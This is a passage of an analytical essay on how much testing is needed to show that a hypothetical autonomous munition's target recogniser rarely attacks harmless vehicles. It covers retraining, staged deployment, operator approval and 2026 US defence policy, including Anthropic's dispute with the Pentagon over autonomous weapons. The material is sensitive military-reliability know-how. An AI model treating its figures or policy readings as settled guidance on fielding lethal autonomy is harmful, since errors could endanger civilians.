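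A better overall score can hide new mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old recogniser wrongly picked out 20 of 10,000 harmless vehicles and the retrained one picks out 12. Retraining might have corrected 15 of the old mistakes and introduced seven new ones. Seven new mistakes in 10,000 give a 95% upper limit of about 13 in 10,000 on the rate of new mistakes. Unless another part of the munition stops those mistakes from becoming attacks, the old version's record cannot support a stricter limit, even if it contained a billion failure-free decisions.

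An assessor should therefore ask for a list of the individual cases that changed, as well as the two scores. The manufacturer can easily produce this list because it already has the test images and both versions. The list should give the type of object in each case, since seven new mistakes on ambulances would matter more than seven on abandoned lorries.

### A successor thought to be better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues showed that an assessor cannot simply reuse beliefs about the old version of a system as a cautious prior for the new one, even though developers usually have reasons to think an update is an improvement.

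An assessor can still use the old record, but more carefully. The new version's failure rate can exceed a limit only if the old version's did or the new version is worse, so the assessor can add the probabilities of the two. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version fails at most once in 10,000 decisions and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the same limit. Starting from that belief, conservative Bayesian inference requires about 1,340 failure-free trials of the new version for 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 decisions. Without the old record, the classical calculation requires 2,995.

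That reduction in trials is useful, but it depends on the 90% degree of belief. The same degree of belief reduced the number of trials by far less in the example of the driverless car that moved from winter to summer conditions.

Claims of improvement are also hard to check when failures are rare. If versions 6 and 7 each made 1,000 decisions without a failure, nobody can tell from those results which was better. At failure rates near one in a million, a manufacturer that says its last 30 updates all improved the munition has no way of knowing whether they did.

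### "Proven in use"

Industrial manufacturers sometimes ask assessors to accept existing software because it has run for years without failing. When Ladkin and Littlewood wrote in 2015, an international standards project was drafting the requirements for calling such software "proven in use".

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common case in which a client wants to use an operating system for a critical function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. By the rule of three, 30 million would be enough to show fewer than one failure in 10 million hours, but they think this approach generally won't work. Each run, from start-up to shutdown, receives a long sequence of inputs with particular timings, and that exact sequence has probably never occurred before. Future use would have to follow the same distribution of sequences, and they say it "remains a mystery" to them how anyone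 could demonstrate this.

The runs may not be independent either. The Linux operating system leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up because its random-number generator needs an unpredictable starting value. Data from one run can therefore carry over into the next.

Taken literally, these conditions would rule out the service record of almost any complicated program. If an assessor can estimate the share of future use that the record does not cover, they can relax the condition about inputs by adding that share to the limit. The condition that the failure probability stays constant is harder to relax, because a munition's service record may span several versions, and the assessor cannot pool their uses without evidence about how the versions differ.

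### How often the software changes

If a version makes 1,000 decisions before it is replaced, its own record cannot support a limit on its failure rate lower than about 3 in 1,000. The table shows how this limit falls with longer use. To indicate the time involved, the last column assumes that a single version made all of the roughly 257,000 drone hits that Ukraine recorded in October 2026.

| Uses before replacement | Best limit from the version's own record | Wrongful engagements allowed in the campaign | Time needed at Ukraine's October rate |
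|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30 | 29 hours |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 12 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1 year |

Those hits came from many kinds of drone, so a single type of munition would take much longer to accumulate as many. Even in this extreme case, a manufacturer that updated its software every two weeks could not demonstrate a failure rate below about 2.6 in 100,000 from one version's record, and it would complete that record only on the day it withdrew the version.

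Pooling test records across versions limits only the average failure probability. If ten versions each make 1,000 decisions without a failure, the 10,000 decisions put their average failure probability below about 3 in 10,000. One of the ten could still have a failure probability of 3 in 1,000 if the others were perfect. The army will use the eleventh version, and the pooled record applies to it only if the manufacturer's updates are all of similar quality.

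### The case for updating quickly

Freezing the software would protect the record, but the failure probability would still change as the enemy learns. Suppose the munition begins a six-month campaign with a failure probability of one in 10,000, and this probability doubles every month as the enemy finds better decoys. If the 100,000 decisions are spread evenly over the six months, the frozen version would make about 105 wrongful engagements.

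Suppose that monthly updates undo the enemy's progress, but one update in 20 introduces a fault that raises the failure probability to one in 1,000 for that month. The expected number of failures is then about 14.5. If the enemy had not adapted, the frozen version would have had ten, and the updates would have done slightly more harm than good. These figures are invented, but they show that whether to update depends on how fast the enemy adapts compared with how often updates go wrong. A commander in a long war could reasonably prefer the updated munition despite its shorter record.

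Fast repair can also limit the total harm. Ladkin and Littlewood cite a 2013 paper by Bishop that derives an upper limit on expected failures and accidents, partly from the fact that engineers correct software after it fails. In the simplest case, if engineers repair each fault after its first failure, a program with 20 faults causes at most 20 wrongful attacks, however long the war lasts. This limit holds only if someone notices every failure, every repair works without adding a fault, and the update reaches all the munitions before the same scene occurs again. A salvo of ten munitions with the same fault would break the last condition within minutes.

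### What American rules require after a change

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires reviewers to verify, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon "with sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires testing of any changes made after the first round of operational tests, with automated tools wherever feasible, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded".

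The directive also specifically covers changes to a weapon's operating states, which for the munition might be searching, tracking and diving. The operational test office can order extra tests of each new or revised state, and changes to how the weapon moves between states may require new tests of the whole system. Retraining could change which objects the munition dives at without changing any of the three states, so a developer could argue that only the general clause on safety features applies.

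Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive does not define that phrase, so developers might disagree about whether a retrained recogniser is a new algorithm or the same algorithm with new data. The directive handles unmodified weapons better, because it requires monitoring to identify when changes in the environment call for more testing.

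Newer rules put more weight on speed. *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September. It describes software as "never done" and calls for continuous testing, with automated feedback on every code change. Developers of AI-enabled capabilities must set measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them in use. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a human must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

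This is sound practice for finding faults quickly, but the instruction does not specify how much retesting a retrained model needs. A benchmark of 10,000 images could satisfy the wording, yet even an error-free result would support an upper limit on the error rate of only 3 in 10,000. The instruction also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that developers use to generate or test software. A similar record for the recogniser itself would show an assessor which version was used in each trial.

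According to MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery*, the Army likewise told test organisations in a memo of 22 July 2026 to use automated testing, accept vendors' test data when feasible, and test in parallel with development. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* suggests that validated results from development could count towards operational findings earlier. That would reduce the number of trials needed if the version stayed the same, but when testing runs in parallel with development, many results will probably come from versions the developer has already replaced.

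DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated rounds of testing to build up evidence over time. It also warns that the performance of black-box software and AI components is unknown in untested scenarios, which is a good reason to compare the versions tested before combining results from different rounds.

### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone weapons and sensors. According to the department's announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services may review a weapon's safety only once for each combination of system, configuration and use, unless "a material change creates a new risk". The memo would not cover the hypothetical munition, which attacks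 vehicles, but other programmes could copy the rule.

The rule is sensible when the weapon and its use are identical, because repeating the review would waste time. The word "configuration" gives a reviewer grounds to treat a retrained recogniser as a different system. But nobody can tell whether retraining has created a new risk without comparing the two versions, and a strict reading of the rule could prevent the review in which someone would ask for that comparison.

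The memo also puts pressure on the reviewer. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. Approvers must grant interim or conditional approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes changes concerning legal reviews but none to the safety rule.

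### When retraining is a material change

Whether a change is material should depend on the limit the army relies on. Under one workable rule, an update would be immaterial if testers can show that it raises the risk of a wrongful attack by no more than a tenth of that limit. For a munition approved at 1%, this takes about 3,000 replayed situations in which the new version makes no new wrongful attack. For one approved at one in a million, it takes about 30 million. The same retraining could therefore be immaterial for the first munition but material for the second.

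Some kinds of change need less evidence than others. If engineers only raise the score an object must reach before the munition attacks, the new version can strike only objects that the old one would have struck in the same scene, so its failure probability in that scene cannot rise. But a munition that holds off more often flies on and meets more objects, so wrongful attacks per flight could still increase.

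Keeping the recogniser separate from the boundary guard also preserves evidence when the recogniser is retrained. The proof that the guard disables the warhead outside the permitted area still holds if the guard's code, processor and connections stay the same. Engineers would only have to check that the new recogniser cannot interfere with the guard.

For any other retraining, the safest default is to treat the change as material until a comparison on fresh recordings shows otherwise. The developer can run the replay, but an independent assessor should choose the recordings and decide in advance how many new wrongful attacks would require the munition to return to range testing.

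## Deciding on use when the required rate has not been shown

The 300 live trials of the hypothetical munition put an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate, but they do not support the claimed rate of one in a million. The buyer could accept the 1% limit, start with a few munitions and expand, restrict how it uses them, or keep them out of service.

### Comparing the munition with people

If the buyer settles for the 1% limit, it has to explain why 1% is acceptable. It could argue that people do no better. If crews who choose each target themselves attack the wrong thing 2% of the time in the same conditions, a munition with a 1% error rate would be an improvement.

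There seems to be no dependable public figure for how often people misidentify targets in combat. Armies investigate some of the mistakes they learn about, but calculating a rate also requires counting the times someone looked at an object and rightly held fire, and few armies have a reason to do that. Even the two friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot in 2003 give error rates from 18% to less than one in a million, depending on the unit of measurement, and these rates mix the crews' errors with the system's.

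A buyer could instead measure human error on a test range by giving crews and munitions the same scenes. Only the scenes where one is right and the other wrong show which is better. Suppose there are five such scenes and the crews were wrong in all of them. If the munition were no better than the crews, the chance of this result would be at most one in 32. At a human error rate of 2%, 300 scenes would produce about six human errors, which could be enough to show that the munition is better. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would take about 50,000 scenes to produce five.

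Showing a small improvement takes much longer. According to Zhao and colleagues, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers if they really are 20% safer, and the cars would kill about 43 people over that distance. By the same formula, if crews are known to attack wrongly 1% of the time, a munition with a rate 20% lower would need about 5,400 trials to show the improvement, with about 43 wrongful attacks. These trials could be run on a test range, where any buses attacked by mistake would be empty.

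Crews on a range are rested and nobody is shooting at them, so they may make fewer mistakes there than they would in combat. Even with the same error rate as the crews they replace, munitions that make ten times as many engagement decisions will make ten times as many wrongful attacks.

### Widening use in stages

The army could also treat early use as a continuation of the test. The 95% upper limit on the expected number of wrongful engagements in the next stage is three times the number of decisions in that stage, divided by the number of failure-free trials and decisions so far. To keep this limit at or below one, each stage can be at most a third as long as the record so far. After 300 failure-free trials, the army could allow 100 decisions, then 133, then 178. Each stage without a wrongful engagement lengthens the record by a third, so reaching three million takes about 32 stages.

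| Stage | Decisions in the stage | Failure-free record afterwards | 95% limit on *p* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 1 in 130 |
| 10 | 1,330 | 5,330 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 20 | 23,700 | 94,600 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 32 | 747,000 | 2.99 million | 1 in a million |

The planned campaign would end during the 21st stage. If the expected number of wrongful attacks in a stage is one, there is still a 63% chance of at least one, so most of the protection comes from stopping the campaign when one occurs. If the munition's true failure rate were 1%, a staged campaign would have a 90% chance of stopping within the first two stages, provided someone noticed the failure.

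Even a munition that exactly met the one-in-a-million claim would have only about a 5% chance of completing all 32 stages. The army therefore needs to decide beforehand what it will do after a single failure.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) extend Strigini and Povyakalo's calculation of the chance of a clean campaign to cover use in stages. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future use that the record covers at the required confidence. It again depends on the prior confidence that the system is free of faults. The table applies their figures to the munition, using those for a 95% chance of a clean stage.

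| Next stage, as a multiple of the record | Prior confidence needed | Decisions allowed after 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 1,500 |
| 1 | 82% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 150 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 60 |
| 0.04 | 7% | 12 |

The first stage of 100 decisions would need about 63% prior confidence. Nobody could defend that figure for a learned recogniser, which has probably already made mistakes on its test images. For such systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest instead using the confidence that the failure probability is too low to matter over the stage in question. For 100 decisions, a failure probability of one in 10,000 would be low enough. By the 20th stage, it would have to be about one in 2.4 million, so the army would need new evidence from elsewhere as the stages grew.

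Prior confidence can also be badly wrong, even for software that experts have checked at great expense. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one-in-67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight.

The method assumes that nothing changes, and it no longer applies after a single mishap. Bishop and colleagues therefore think it suits the whole life of a heavy truck in a mine or a driverless metro train, but only the earliest period of use of a car on public roads. The munition is more like the car than the truck or the train.

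A growing fleet also reaches the horizon sooner. With the multiple of five, a failure-free year with a constant number of vehicles covers the next five years. If the fleet grew steadily from zero during that year and keeps growing at the same rate, the year covers only about the next year and a half. The same would apply to an army that fired more munitions each month.

The ethical objection to staged use is that, once the munition leaves the range, every trial is a real engagement decision near people who never agreed to take part. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a set of slides on driverless cars, similarly concludes that "safety testing" on the road without a driver is itself unsafe, and that expanding the test gradually will not fix this.

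The objection is a strong one, although it also applies to some extent to the first use of any new weapon. The army could partly address it by having an operator approve every attack in the early stages. The attacks the recogniser proposed would still count as trials, and most of its mistakes would harm nobody if the operator caught them.

Someone must then find out what each object was, including the ones the operator spared. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem for a car's safety monitor. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, this doesn't show that braking was necessary. They suggest logging the software version, inputs and conditions for each decision, and determining the right answer independently of the system's score. If the army detected only half of the wrongful attacks, each decision in the field would count as half a trial, and the 32 stages would become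 about 60.

### Limiting exposure and harm

Restrictions on use can reduce the number of wrongful attacks even without new evidence about the recogniser's failure rate. The table starts from the campaign of 20,000 munitions, each making five decisions during a one-hour search, and the 1% limit from the live trials.

| Restriction | Calculation | Limit on expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
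| None | 100,000 × 1% | 1,000 |
| Search of 12 minutes instead of an hour | 20,000 × 1% | 200 |
| 2,000 munitions instead of 20,000 | 10,000 × 1% | 100 |
| Operator who misses at most one mistake in 20 | 100,000 × 1% × 5% | 50 |
| Area where at most one object in 100 is harmless | 100,000 × 1% × 1% | 10 |
| All four | 2,000 × 1% × 5% × 1% | 0.01 |

With all four restrictions, the limit is 0.01 wrongful engagements, a tenth of the 0.1 that the manufacturer's claim implies for the full campaign. Much of the reduction comes from the munitions making 2,000 decisions instead of 100,000. The limit per decision is five in a million, which is still five times the claimed rate.

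The calculation for the area assumes that all 300 live trials used harmless objects like those in the area, and that the army's estimate of the share of harmless objects is still correct when the munition arrives. A verified boundary guard could enforce the limits on area and time, but it could not check that estimate.

Limiting the number of munitions caps the number of wrongful attacks even if every other assumption is wrong. Each munition can strike only once, so 2,000 of them can carry out at most 2,000 wrongful attacks. Releasing them one at a time and checking each result would also keep the same error from recurring across a whole salvo.

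Restricting the type of target changes the failure probability instead. If the munition could attack only transmitting radars, it would presumably ignore tractors. But the manufacturer could not claim a particular lower rate until it had tested the restricted version.

A smaller warhead would reduce the harm from each strike, including strikes on the intended target. The Pentagon's directive may take little account of this. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2012 text defined an unintended engagement by the damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, whereas the 2023 text refers to the use of force against them. On that reading, killing bystanders beside the intended tank would no longer make a strike an unintended engagement. An official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition.

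Human approval may prevent the most mistakes, but a munition that needs it is no longer an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The value of approval depends on how often operators catch errors, and there seems to be no good public figure for that in combat either. Testers can measure the rate with staged mistakes, and operators who caught all 59 would support the table's figure of one in 20 missed. The staged mistakes should be ones the recogniser makes, because if the software mistakes a harvester for a target in low sun, a tired person looking at the same image may make the same mistake. The munition must also hold fire when it loses contact with the operator, or an enemy could remove the safeguard by jamming the link.

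### Keeping the weapon out of service

Human Rights Watch wants states to prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. The Pentagon's directive says that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be appropriate for these weapons. This argument does not depend on the failure rate, so three million failure-free trials would not rebut it.

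A narrower argument is that officials should assume a weapon doesn't meet its requirement unless someone can show that it does. The people at risk can't check the weapon themselves, so it seems right to put the burden of proof on those who want to use it. But a strict version of this rule would also exclude fuzes, whose one-in-a-million figure comes largely from calculation, and any weapon aimed by people whose error rate nobody has measured.

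In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused on grounds of reliability to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough" for this. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

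The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed, according to SecurityWeek. Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying that the military did not want AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". But Michael told Pirate Wires that a planned missile shield would have about 90 seconds to destroy a missile from orbit, which makes automation necessary. The two statements are compatible if "human involvement" can mean switching the system on beforehand.

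The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A judge in California blocked one designation in August (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

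Amodei feared that unreliable weapons would endanger troops and civilians, while the Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse to work during an operation and that people would die as a result. The appeals court found the Pentagon's concern reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Amodei's statement gives no failure rate, and the courts based these rulings on procurement law and the company's rights. The dispute is also weak evidence about the invented munition because, unlike Claude, the munition's recogniser is built for one task.

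Michael's argument about time is strong for missile defence, where few harmless objects look like an incoming warhead and a failure to fire could kill thousands. It is much weaker for a munition searching farmland, because the munition can usually keep flying instead of attacking. Michael said that autonomous systems have "different risk levels", according to The Cipher Brief.

A more general reply is that delay leads to deaths because armies go on using older weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the army would otherwise shell the same vehicles and hit 50 wrong targets over a six-month campaign. The munition would do better if its failure probability were below one in 2,000. Showing that takes about 6,000 failure-free trials, 5,700 more than the manufacturer has. At 100 a day, the extra trials would take 57 days, during which the artillery would hit about 16 wrong targets. Using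 the munition immediately and without restrictions could cause as many as 1,000 wrongful attacks over the campaign. The harm from delay is therefore a good reason to drop the one-in-a-million requirement, but not to skip the 5,700 trials.

American policy now favours speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the White House's June memorandum as a move from cautious governance first to "speed of adoption first". On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and set up Project Agincourt, a team to prepare it. He argued that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The next day the Army ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires", roughly artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028, the National Law Review reports.

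A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing, so the organisation responsible for spreading these weapons would also help judge whether they were ready. There is little public record of the existing senior review stopping any weapon. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it.

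A memo of 30 November confirmed that the new command should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but none for reliability. A programme that began live trials on the day of Hegseth's announcement and ran ten a day without a failure would complete about 3,660 by the October deadline, enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,200. The invented munition's manufacturer would need about 16 trials a day to complete the 5,700 required for the comparison with artillery, and more than 8,000 a day to show a failure rate below one in a million.
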